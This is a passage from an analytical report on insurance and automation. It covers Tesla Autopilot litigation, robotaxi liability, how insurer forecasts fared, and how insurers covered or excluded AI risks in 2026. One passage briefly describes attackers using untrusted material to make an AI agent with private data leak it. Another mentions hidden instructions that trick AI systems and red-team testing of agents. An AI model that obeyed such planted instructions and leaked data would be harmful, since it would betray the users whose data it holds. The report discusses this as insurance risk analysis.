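| Cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limit punitive damages to the size of Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Remove punitive damages | $42.6 million | none | $42.6 million |
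| Find Tesla not liable | none | none | none |

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Leaving aside legal costs and interest, refusing will have saved Tesla money only if the appeals court clears the company or removes almost all the punitive damages.

A recent precedent favors Tesla. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages over another fatal 2019 crash, ruling that the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury (Capriel (2025), in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). Soon after the Benavides verdict, a law professor's post for Marquette University Law School (2025) warned that the verdict might not survive an appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld it, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's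 decision, according to Carrier Management (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there.

Business groups supporting Tesla argue that the verdict punishes innovation. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they say that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that Tesla might have reduced its liability by leaving out driver assistance. RAND discussed the same fear in 2009 and 2014, that liability could delay systems that make driving safer overall.

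The argument is weaker if McGee looked for his phone because he trusted Autopilot to stop the car. Electrek says he did, and blames Tesla's marketing. The law firm Hanson Bridgett noted that Tesla's descriptions of Autopilot made bold claims, whereas RAND had expected manufacturers to protect themselves by understating what driver assistance could do.

Autopilot needs a driver to monitor it, so the car was not "driving itself" as Britain's Act defines it, and neither the Act nor a promise like Volvo's would have settled this case. Britain is also trying to prevent the misunderstanding. From January 7, 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving" and "autonomous driving" to market cars to the British public unless the government has listed or authorised the cars. That appears to rule out a name like Full Self-Driving for a system that a human must supervise.

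### Could a few huge verdicts outweigh fewer crashes?

In October 2026, a leading underwriter warned that even if robotaxis injure fewer people, insurers might not pay less in US courts, according to Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026). The industry calls a verdict "nuclear" when it is far larger than the injuries would usually lead to.

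At the claim rates in the second Swiss Re study of Waymo, and the average US cost per claim, the injury claims from a billion miles of driving would cost:

Human drivers: 1,030 × $24,281 ≈ $25.0 million

Robotaxis: 80 × $24,281 ≈ $1.9 million

The robotaxis save about $23.1 million. Their average claim could cost almost 13 times as much, about $313,000, before the saving disappeared. But a single very large verdict can raise the average by more than that. If one of the 80 claims ends in a $50 million verdict, the robotaxis' total becomes:

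79 × $24,281 + $50 million ≈ $51.9 million

That is twice the cost of the human drivers, even with 92% fewer claims. A verdict as large as the one against Tesla would cancel the savings from about 10.5 billion miles.

Removing the driver could also increase the manufacturer's share of each verdict. In the Benavides case, the jury assigned 67% of the blame to the driver, McGee. If the same crash had involved a driverless car that was entirely at fault, its manufacturer or operator could have owed the full $129 million in compensation, three times Tesla's share, before any punitive damages.

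The underwriter's warning is therefore plausible, but an insurer does not necessarily pay all of a large verdict. If the policy is capped at $5 million per crash, the insurer in the example above pays $6.9 million in total, still far less than it would for human drivers. The robotaxi company pays the other $45 million itself. Some states also forbid insurers from paying punitive damages. The danger is greatest for companies that self-insure and for insurers or reinsurers that cover the largest losses.

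The comparison is also somewhat unfair to robotaxis, because low policy limits hold down the average claim against a human driver. A robotaxi company that pays a badly injured person in full looks more expensive to insure than a driver whose victim was not fully compensated. That part of the difference is a real expense for insurers, but it does not mean robotaxis do more harm.

Nobody yet knows how often robotaxis will cause the crashes that lead to these verdicts. Weightmans also points out that one faulty update can affect thousands of vehicles at once. An insurer can usually count on its customers not all making the same mistake in the same week, but not when it insures a fleet running the same software.

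### Cybercab owners have to find their own insurance

Tesla's Cybercab ought to be the clearest example of the forecast shift in responsibility from drivers to manufacturers, because it has no steering wheel or pedals. When production began in 2026, *Tesla Cybercab production begins as shake-up for rideshare insurance looms* (Lucas, 2026) predicted that driverless fleets would move responsibility away from individuals.

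But Tesla is leaving buyers to arrange their own insurance, according to *Roamly Targets Tesla* (Scott, 2026). Tesla had recently opened orders to selected customers and planned to start deliveries in December. On November 18, Roamly, an insurance business, announced a policy for Cybercab owners that uses data from the car. Scott's account relies on Roamly's announcement, and Roamly benefits if buyers believe other insurers will not cover them.

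Owners are not liable for everything a Cybercab does just because they buy its insurance. If an owner did nothing wrong, their liability insurer may owe nothing. Suppose the car injures a pedestrian, who loses $300,000. If the state holds the owner responsible, perhaps because they neglected the brakes, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit. Otherwise, the pedestrian may have to sue Tesla and prove that the car was defective. In Britain, the insurer would have to pay the pedestrian in either case if the Cybercab was on the government's list.

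So the forecasters may still be right about who is legally to blame, even though the owner pays the premiums. If owners' insurers pay most claims and rarely recover the money from Tesla, owners will bear much of the cost of Tesla's software mistakes. Insurers could charge more to cover a Cybercab that crashes often, but this would affect Tesla only through lower sales, as with its other cars.

Federal regulators could affect these claims. NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified a car without ordinary controls, and whether Tesla decided that some safety requirements did not apply (Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026)). A finding that the Cybercab broke the rules would help anyone trying to prove a defect. It could also limit the number of claims if Tesla then had to seek the exemption it says it does not need, which allows Amazon's Zoox to make only 2,500 of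 its purpose-built robotaxis a year.

### Who has made manufacturers pay

In Britain, Parliament acted before insurers did, requiring them to pay for crashes caused by self-driving cars years before such cars were carrying passengers. In the United States, the victims of a crash acted first by suing Tesla. Roamly offered its Cybercab policy before deliveries began, but only after Tesla had decided to leave insurance to the owners.

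The American Property Casualty Insurance Association joined the brief supporting Tesla, even though drivers' insurers might otherwise have to pay some of the damages charged to Tesla. The association's members have nearly 63% of the US market for property and liability insurance, and they write more than two-thirds of commercial insurance in Florida. They probably have more to lose from large awards against businesses of every kind than they could gain by passing the cost of some car crashes to Tesla.

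An insurer trying to recover money from a manufacturer would have the same trouble getting evidence as the Benavides family. Tesla told the family that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher then recovered it. Tesla called this an honest mistake, but the judge penalised it in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. That kind of investigation is worth paying for when a family is seeking tens of millions of dollars, but not when an insurer is trying to recover an ordinary $24,000 injury claim.

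Court records are also a poor guide to how often manufacturers pay. Fortune reported that many similar cases against Tesla were dismissed or settled before trial. Insurers and manufacturers can also settle privately, and a manufacturer may prefer to do so if a trial would reveal how its software works. Insurers could show whether liability is shifting to manufacturers by publishing the total they recover from them each year, without identifying individual cases.

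Legislators could still limit what manufacturers owe. A Florida bill would have restricted their liability for advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it next session.

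## How the forecasts fared

By late 2026, two of the five forecasts had partly come true, and events had so far gone against the other three. The first forecast has two rows in the table below because PwC's date has passed and KPMG's dates have not.

| Forecast | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurance losses would fall 10% by 2025 (PwC) | Liability losses were 64% higher in 2024 than in 2015 | Not so far, and the date has passed |
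| Car insurance would shrink by 60% by 2040, or 71% by 2050 (KPMG) | Households' premiums reached $370 billion in 2025 | Not yet due, but off course |
| Discounts would speed the adoption of safer systems | Automatic braking spread through ratings and a pledge; Lemonade's large discount began only in January 2026 | Not so far |
| Insurers would decide which vehicles could operate | California's DMV stopped Cruise and restricted Waymo; no insurer is known to have blocked a launch | Not so far |
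| Liability would move from drivers to manufacturers | Britain has the law but few cars it applies to; a US jury put a third of the blame on Tesla | Partly |
| Telematics would let insurers price behaviour | Insurers offer it widely, but most drivers decline | Partly |

Two of these verdicts are a little harsh. Hardly anyone made the strong form of the forecast that insurers would decide what could operate. Insurers did offer discounts, as RAND said they might, but they were too small to affect which cars people bought.

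### The market grew instead

The NAIC's totals for private car insurance come from PropertyCasualty360's *Top 10 personal auto carriers for 2015* (2016), Agency Checklists (2020), CollisionWeek's *NAIC Reports Lower Auto Insurance Premiums Earned* (2021), Autobody News' *Top U.S. Auto Insurers Expand Market Share in 2024, Led by Progressive* and CollisionWeek's *Progressive Closes Gap with State Farm* (2026). Written premiums are the total price of policies sold in a year, and earned premiums are the part that pays for cover already provided.

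| Year | Written premiums | Earned premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $199.6 billion | |
| 2018 | $246.1 billion | $242.1 billion |
| 2019 | $253.2 billion | $251.0 billion |
| 2020 | | $250 billion |
| 2023 | $316.7 billion | |
| 2024 | $359.0 billion | $349.9 billion |
| 2025 | | $369.6 billion |

PropertyCasualty360 labels the 2015 figure as the total for the 25 largest insurers, though it appears to cover the whole market. On that reading, written premiums grew by 80% in nine years. Consumer prices rose by about 33%, so the real growth was:

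1.80 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 1.35, or 35%

The increase in the number of cars explains only part of the growth in liability premiums. Premiums grew 19% between 2019 and 2023, while the number of insured vehicles grew 5.5%, according to NAIC (2026), so the premium per vehicle rose by about 13%.

The forecasts look slightly better when premiums are measured against GDP. *Increasing Inflation on Liability Insurance* (Lynch and Nibbelin, 2025), a paper for the Insurance Information Institute, an insurers' association, calculates that households' liability premiums were 4.3% lower relative to GDP in 2024 than in 2019. But the losses those premiums pay for were 0.6% higher on the same measure.

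### Fewer claims, but more expensive ones

Lynch and Nibbelin also found that personal liability claims fell by 44.5% relative to GDP between 2015 and 2024. That sounds like a collapse in crashes, but they did not adjust GDP for inflation, so rising prices alone would make the ratio fall. Dividing their total losses by their average claim gives the number of claims:

2015: $85.4 billion ÷ $3,371 ≈ 25.3 million

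2024: $140.0 billion ÷ $6,247 ≈ 22.4 million

The number of claims therefore fell by about 12%, while the average cost of a claim rose by 85%. If that cost had risen only as fast as consumer prices, liability losses would have fallen by 12% in real terms, close to the 10% that PwC forecast for all car insurance. PwC was roughly right about how often people would claim, at least for liability, but badly wrong about the cost of those claims.

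The cheapest policies followed the same pattern. The US Treasury examined policies that provide only the minimum cover each state requires, in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on Personal Auto Insurance Markets and Technological Change* (2025). Between 2016 and 2022, claims fell from 6.07 to 4.57 per 100 vehicles, and the average claim rose from $5,127 to $6,182. The loss cost per vehicle changed from:

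0.0607 × $5,127 ≈ $311

to:

0.0457 × $6,182 ≈ $283

That is a fall of 9%, but the average premium for these policies rose from $416 in 2015 to $550 in 2022. KPMG had expected competition to force premiums down along with losses. The comparison is rough because the office had less data on claims than on premiums, and the pandemic reduced driving in some of these years.

### Repairs, injuries and lawsuits

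Nobody has published a clear breakdown of the rise in premiums into repair costs, medical costs and lawsuits, but industry data that Lynch and Nibbelin reproduce allow a rough split of liability costs between property damage and injuries. The loss costs below are the number of claims multiplied by the average payment.

| | First quarter of 2020 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims per 100 vehicles | 3.27 | 2.51 |
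| Average property damage claim | $4,319 | $6,558 |
| Property damage loss cost per vehicle | $141 | $165 |
| Injury claims per 100 vehicles | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Average injury claim | $21,282 | $31,556 |
| Injury loss cost per vehicle | $166 | $237 |

Injuries account for about $71 of the $94 increase, or three-quarters. Property damage claims became more expensive at a similar rate, but there were 23% fewer of them, which offset much of the rise. The average property damage claim rose by 13.1% a year until early 2023 and by 2.4% a year after that, while the average injury claim kept rising by about 8% a year.

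An injury payment covers medical bills, lost earnings, compensation for pain and often a lawyer's fee. Lynch and Nibbelin looked for unusual growth in liability costs by measuring how much claims grow after insurers first record them. If inflation is steady, claims from each year should grow by about the same proportion before they are settled, but that proportion has been increasing. Compared with the pattern in 2008, the increase added $92–102 billion to personal liability losses from 2015 to 2024, or about 9% of the total.

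The method detects this extra inflation without identifying its cause. For that, Lynch and Nibbelin cite another study by the institute, which estimated that growth in motor vehicle lawsuits cost $42.8 billion from 2014 to 2023. That is about a third of the extra inflation in all car liability insurance. If the same third applied to households' policies, lawsuits would have added:

9% ÷ 3 = 3%

to personal liability losses over the decade. Lynch and Nibbelin call the comparison between the two studies "inherently precarious". The institute also describes the lawsuits as "legal system abuse", which is the industry's side of a political argument.

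Lawsuits may matter more to robotaxi fleets, which buy commercial cover. The extra inflation came to 23–31% of commercial car liability losses, and the average commercial claim nearly doubled between 2015 and 2024. Commercial policies' share of all car liability losses rose from 15% to 19%. KPMG had forecast that the commercial share would rise because households would use shared fleets. There are still few robotaxis, so costlier claims explain the rise better so far.

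Repair costs matter most for coverage of damage to the policyholder's own car, which made up 44% of premiums in 2024. The NAIC reports that the average collision claim rose 17.6% in 2022, to $7,191. Cars also spent longer in the workshop. The average rental during an insurance claim lasted just over 13 days in 2021 and 18.7 days in 2023, before falling to 16.7 days in early 2025, according to an industry submission to the Maryland Insurance Administration.

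Some of this expense comes from the technology that was supposed to make insurance cheaper. Lynch, in *Driving Costs Higher*, cites an estimate that electronics make up 40% of the cost of a new car. He lists repairs among the main reasons car insurance prices rose 20.3% in 2023, the largest rise since 1976. KPMG and PwC had warned that repairs would become more expensive.

Insurers also raised premiums to recover earlier losses. Collision Repair Mag's *Insurance Profits* reports that on cover for policyholders' own cars, insurers lost 12.9% of premiums in 2022 and 3.4% in 2023, then made 12.6% in 2024. They collected $22.8 billion more for this cover in 2024 than in 2023, even though claims losses fell. The NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026) shows that premium growth slowed in 2025.

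### Forecasts for 2040 and 2050

A forecast for 2040 or 2050 cannot fail in 2026. It can only be off course, and KPMG's is a long way off. It expected personal car insurers to pay $49 billion in losses in 2040. At the industry's average loss ratio of 61.5%, they paid or set aside about this much in 2025:

$369.6 billion × 0.615 ≈ $227 billion

To reach $49 billion by 2040, losses would have to fall by 78%, or almost 10% a year for 15 years. Adjusted for inflation since 2013, KPMG's starting year, the required fall is still about 70%.

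KPMG expected the average accident to cost 2.5 times as much by 2040, a rise of about 3.5% a year over 27 years. The average liability claim has been rising by 7.1% a year, which would make it 2.5 times as expensive in 13 years.

Timing is an even bigger obstacle. KPMG allowed at least 15 years for owners to replace or retrofit older vehicles once every new one had autonomous capabilities. Even if all new cars could drive themselves from 2027, that would take until at least 2042. The 2050 forecast leaves more time, and a sudden move from private cars to robotaxis could shrink households' car insurance faster than the replacement of private cars would. Celent's 2016 forecast covered about 15 years, so it has until around 2031, but Celent had become less confident in it by 2019.

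### Where insurers changed something

Insurers' joint crash ratings were their clearest influence on what manufacturers built. Insurers also went to court together over airbags, and the court action had more effect than their airbag discounts.

Market shares help explain why insurers did this together. Progressive has just overtaken State Farm as the largest US car insurer, by the estimate of Rupawala, Woleben and Zawacki (2026), in *Progressive now No. 1 US private auto insurer for full 12 months*. The two had 37.2% of the market in 2025, split almost equally. Suppose one of them spent $10 million on research that led to safer cars and cut the whole industry's claims by $40 million. Its own share of the saving would be:

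0.186 × $40 million ≈ $7.4 million

An insurer that spent $10 million alone would lose $2.6 million, while its rivals would save $32.6 million without paying anything. The insurers that support IIHS write 94% of private car liability premiums, so together they would save almost $38 million for the same $10 million.

Individual pricing had its clearest effect in telematics, but the improvement stopped when the monitoring stopped, and the discount may not have been the main cause. An insurer can keep more of the benefit from telematics than from a crash test because rivals cannot see its telematics scores. Progressive, an early user of telematics, has gained more than 16 percentage points of market share in 30 years. Rupawala and colleagues attribute the gain to its use of technology in general, so telematics may explain only part of it.

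Elsewhere, insurers mostly followed decisions made by others. Tesla released its software before insurers decided how to price it, and NHTSA's investigation led to the Autopilot recall. Parliament required British insurers to pay first for self-driving crashes, and a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay part of the damages for a crash involving Autopilot. Insurers led in part on automatic braking. Manufacturers invented it, but IIHS began rating it in 2013, 11 years before NHTSA issued a rule.

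### Conditions that went with influence

Insurers had the most influence where they could learn from many similar claims and where car buyers could see the result. The table compares crash ratings, including those for automatic braking, with three of the other cases.

| Condition | Crash ratings | Telematics | Tesla's driver assistance | US robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small losses | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few at first | Few |
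| Shared claims data | Yes, through HLDI | No, insurers keep their scores | Partly | Very little |
| Compulsory cover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but many states accept self-insurance |
| Many similar policyholders | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the software keeps changing | No, a few fleets |
| A buyer who sees the rating | Yes | The driver sees a discount | The owner sees a premium | No |
| What insurers changed | Car design | Driving, while monitored | Mainly who insured the cars | Nothing visible |

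Insurers can tell whether a new system works when claims are frequent. At the rate in early 2025, a million ordinary cars produce about 25,000 property damage claims a year, and that total typically varies by less than 1% by chance. Waymo had nine such claims over 25.3 million miles, a number that could easily vary by a third by chance. An insurer could see that Waymo was safer than human drivers, but could not have told whether one software update was 10% better than the last.

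Compulsory cover applied in all four cases, so it does not explain the differences by itself. It probably helped indirectly, because when nearly everyone has to buy insurance, insurers see most of the country's claims and have a steady income to fund research.

Manufacturers have a reason to respond to a rating when buyers see it. A robotaxi passenger sees neither the premium nor the insurer's terms, so an insurer that disliked a fleet's software would have to press the operator directly. The conditions tended to occur together, and four cases are too few to show which mattered most.

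### Could insurers have more influence than this?

The best argument for insurers having a larger role is that they publish their crash ratings but impose conditions and refuse cover in private, so the ratings are easier to find in public records.

Compulsory insurance can also let insurers decide which cars may be driven. Lenders require insurance on the cars they finance, so someone who borrows money to buy a Cybercab will probably need an insurer's agreement even where the state requires little. Insurers do restrict cover when they are losing money. Rupawala and colleagues describe "considerable retrenchment" in car insurance from late 2021 to early 2024, when claims costs were rising quickly. Insurers were responding to losses on ordinary cars, but they could also restrict cover for a vehicle they thought dangerous.

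Individual drivers, though, can easily get around the licence. States keep a last-resort market, which accounted for about 1% of premiums in 2020, for people whom ordinary insurers turn down. About 14% of drivers had no insurance in 2022, according to an industry estimate cited by the Federal Insurance Office. A robotaxi company cannot hide as easily as an uninsured driver, but in many states it can self-insure.

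Most insurers have to file their rates with a state regulator, which limits how they can set prices. As of 2019, 28 states and the District of Columbia let insurers start using new rates before approval, but regulators could still disallow them. The share of decisions in which regulators grant a smaller increase than the insurer requested has risen by 10 percentage points, according to the Insurance Information Institute. An insurer that wanted to charge much more for a particular car might have to justify the increase with claims data it did not yet have, whereas IIHS can publish a poor rating without a regulator's approval.

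Competition limits insurers further. Every state has at least 50 car insurers, and 41 states have at least 100. If 49 insurers refuse to cover a car and one accepts, the owner can still drive it. Insurers might keep the car off the road if they all refused together, but competitors that agree to refuse a customer risk breaking antitrust law.

Insurers' influence could also shrink if more of the forecasts come true. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect liability for crashes to move from drivers to manufacturers. They also expect demand for car insurance to fall, because manufacturers can self-insure more easily than drivers. Some of them work for Aioi Nissay Dowa, a car insurer that would presumably lose business if this happened.

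The arithmetic supports them. At 0.75 injury claims per 100 vehicles, a manufacturer responsible for a million cars would face about 7,500 injury claims a year. If the claims are independent, chance would typically move that number by:

√7,500 ≈ 87, or about 1.2%

A manufacturer can budget for a cost that predictable without buying insurance, whereas one injury claim could ruin a driver. The manufacturer would still have reason to insure against a faulty update that caused thousands of crashes at once, or a verdict like the one against Tesla. Outside insurers would then mainly cover rare, very large losses, on which they have the least claims data.

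## What insurers cover and exclude for AI in 2026

Most customers whose AI risks insurers must consider are ordinary businesses that use AI, such as a shop with a chatbot. Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from those businesses' policies, while a few specialists sell cover for it. The much smaller group of companies that develop frontier models can buy some liability cover, but much less than they might need.

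### The standard exclusions

US businesses commonly buy general liability insurance. It pays when a business injures someone, damages their property, or causes what the policies call "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. Many existing policies do not mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay for AI losses that it did not consider when it set the price. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent" exposure.

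Since January 2026, insurers have been able to remove this exposure with standard wording from ISO, which drafts policy forms that many US insurers use. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives summaries of three forms from ISO's parent company, Verisk:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
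- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI from cover for a company's products and completed work.

Suppose a customer asks a hardware chain's generative AI chatbot how to clear a drain, mixes two products as it suggests, and inhales toxic gas. He wins $400,000 in damages, and the chain's lawyers cost another $150,000. An ordinary policy with a $1 million limit would normally cover both. If the policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer can refuse, and the chain has to pay the $550,000 itself.

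The result depends on the kind of harm as well as the form:

| What the chatbot does | Ordinary policy | With CG 40 47 | With CG 40 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives advice that injures a customer | Pays | Does not pay | Pays |
| Falsely calls a rival shop a fraud | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Misstates the refund policy, costing a customer money | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay |

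The exclusion does not affect whether the refund is covered, because general liability insurance does not usually cover purely financial losses. A business would need professional or technology liability insurance for those losses.

The chain and the insurer would still argue about what "arising out of" means. If an employee read the chatbot's advice aloud to the customer, the chain could say the injury arose from the employee's carelessness. The insurer would reply that the advice came from the chatbot.

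An exclusion gives the chain more reason to supervise its chatbot, because the chain bears the whole loss. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect the chatbot or charge less for a safer one. In Trout's terms, an exclusion removes both the carelessness that insurance adds and the insurer's prevention of harm, so harm returns to its uninsured level. If the chain can't pay the $550,000, the customer may go uncompensated.

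Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under that wording, an insurer could refuse a claim merely because the person suing said that AI was involved. Lawyers who want the insurer to pay would then have a reason to leave AI out of their complaints, which would make it harder for insurers to learn how often AI causes losses.

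### How many insurers use them?

The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions during the year, and names Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway among those filing.

Neither figure measures how many policies contain an exclusion. Insurers often have to file new wording with a state before they can use it, and a large group may file the same wording for several subsidiaries in dozens of states. AIG obtained permission to use its exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that the filings would probably lead to wider use, but that nobody would know how wide until policies came up for renewal.

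CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI use in the United States and is "regulating by withdrawal". This may prove right, but the evidence so far mostly shows that insurers are allowed to withdraw coverage, not that they have done so. The paper accepts that today's general policies are usually understood to cover AI. If a business's policy still covers its chatbot, insurance has given the business little reason to change the chatbot.

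The paper also reproduces a chart that makes cover look scarcer than it is. The Geneva Association, an insurer-funded research body, adapted the chart from work by the insurance broker Aon. It compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it shows cover as available in 13, limited in nine and "excluded" in the other 90, or about 80%.

But a business doesn't need every policy to cover every risk. Employment liability insurance should cover a biased hiring tool, so it doesn't matter that the company's cyber policy won't. If each of the 14 risks were fully covered by exactly one kind of policy, 98 of the 112 combinations (88%) would still be "excluded". It would be more useful to count the risks that no policy covers. CSIS says there are some, but the 80% figure doesn't show how many.

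### Specialist cover

In a more detailed study, Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products, using material that was public by May 2026. Only 14 of the 26 products offer AI cover. Six are older kinds of policy that may cover AI without mentioning it, and six are exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or not addressed, and settled disagreements by discussion.

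Insurers' public material suggests that they are specialising in different AI risks. For example, Munich Re emphasises models that perform worse than promised, Armilla emphasises false output, and the cyber insurer Coalition emphasises deepfakes. A company worried about several of these risks may therefore need more than one policy.

The study probably overstates how much cover exists. It counted a risk as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, although the contract might contain conditions that prevent payment. The study therefore calls its count an upper bound. The 55 threats also overlap. Several involve hidden instructions that trick an AI system into misbehaving, and an insurer could treat those as one risk.

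Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, mainly against "drift", which happens when conditions change and a model becomes less accurate. A simplified example shows how such a guarantee can work. A software company promises a lender that its tool will catch 95% of fraudulent mortgage applications, and agrees to pay $10,000 for each one it misses beyond the other 5%. Munich Re insures the promise. If 2,000 fraudulent applications arrive, the tool is allowed to miss 100. If it misses 160, the payment is:

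(160 − 100) × $10,000 = $600,000

An insurer has good reason to test such a tool before covering it, because every mistake costs the insurer money. Mistakes are frequent enough for it to notice a decline, as car insurers can with ordinary crashes. According to CSIS, Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. But this kind of guarantee covers only what the contract measures. A tool could catch 95% of frauds and still wrongly reject honest applicants.

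Armilla started by assessing other companies' AI models, and in April 2025 it launched liability cover backed by Lloyd's insurers. Assessing a model before insuring it should help Armilla avoid the worst risks, though the assessment becomes outdated when the customer changes the model or uses it for something new.

Testudo concentrates on lawsuits. By its count, the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Growth of 137% in the last year of that period is better evidence that lawsuits are becoming more common, because a cumulative total can only rise and this one began when few people used the technology. Testudo sells insurance against these lawsuits, so it benefits if businesses are worried about them. Lawsuit data can help an insurer decide which industries to charge more, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular customer's system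 is safe.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) comes closest to copying the car insurers' crash-test institute, IIHS. Two of its founders, Dattani and Kvist, have cited IIHS's record as a model for AI. AIUC publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its requirements cover subjects such as security, privacy and reliability. When a company seeks certification, an outside auditor checks its safeguards, and testers attack its agent to see whether it misbehaves, repeating the tests during the year. A company that passes can show its certificate to customers and use it to seek insurance.

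Unlike IIHS crash ratings, AIUC-1 certification is voluntary, so a buyer who sees no certificate can't tell whether the company failed or never applied. A carmaker can't avoid a bad rating by staying away, because IIHS chooses which cars to test and publishes the poor results. AIUC-1 could still become influential if large customers refused to buy AI agents that weren't certified.

Other insurers rely more on what customers tell them. Beazley's underwriters ask how a business manages its AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI cover at $25–50 million per customer, which would be plenty for the hardware chain but very little for a frontier developer.

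### Have the checks changed any products?

There is little public evidence that insurers' checks have made AI products safer. Munich Re evaluated the mortgage tool before selling cover, but the tool might have been just as good without the evaluation. Certificates are also weak evidence, because companies with safe products may be more willing to apply for them. Better evidence would be a published record of a failed test, the change the company made, and the result of the auditor's retest.

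Most insurers know too little about their customers' AI to run such tests. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, the Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers often could not tell whether a customer was using AI in its ordinary business. The association said most of the answers were based on opinion rather than data.

Cyber insurance is the precedent that AI insurers usually have in mind, and the CSIS paper draws two different lessons from it. In one passage, it credits cyber underwriters with determining companies' security practices. In another, it states that the market matured without any way to verify what customers did, so insurers priced risk without making customers reduce it. Both could be partly true if insurers persuaded companies to adopt certain safeguards but seldom checked how well they worked. If AI insurance followed the same pattern, insurers would collect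 many questionnaires but do little testing.

Weak demand is unlikely to hold back the market for AI cover. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. People are more willing to pay in a survey than when they renew a policy, but even a fraction of that demand would support a much larger market.

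### One model, thousands of customers

Insurers are reluctant to expand partly because many of their customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million AI loss. If the losses are independent, it expects to pay:

1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It would pay $10 million a year on average, and less than about $20 million in almost every year. Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance per year of a fault that costs each of them $1 million. The average annual loss is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other one, which could bankrupt it.

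Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that turned into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues consider this the one new problem in AI insurance, and most other AI risks variations on ones that insurers already know. Some of those risks would be better reduced than insured. For example, if an agent reads private data, takes in untrusted material and can send messages to outsiders, an attacker can use the material to make it leak the data.

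The Geneva Association assessed generative AI against nine traditional criteria for insurability and found that it failed three. Two of these concern the largest possible loss and how much more customers know about their AI than insurers do. In one place CSIS identifies the third as how often losses occur, and in another as their average cost. Insurers lack good data on both.

The paper argues that the cost is unpredictable, citing losses that range from C$812, over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes them all to AI confidently producing false content, but the copyright case was about how Anthropic obtained books, and another example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a deepfake fraud. An insurer would price those risks separately, as car insurers do with theft and injury, so the range for any one of them should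 be narrower.

### What frontier developers have

OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, the Financial Times reported in October 2025, though a person familiar with the policy disputed the figure as too high. Even at $300 million, the cover would have paid only a fifth of a settlement as large as Anthropic's:

$300 million ÷ $1.5 billion = 20%

Anthropic agreed to that settlement in 2025 with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Its insurance did not pay the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The insurers' share matters for judging their influence, because if they paid very little, they had little reason to examine how the company obtained its training data.

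Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, on October 26. Anthropic warned investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

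*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as telling investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so this warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. It may also be too mild. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business. Either way, the point about capacity fits what Kalinich has said, that the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for AI developers.

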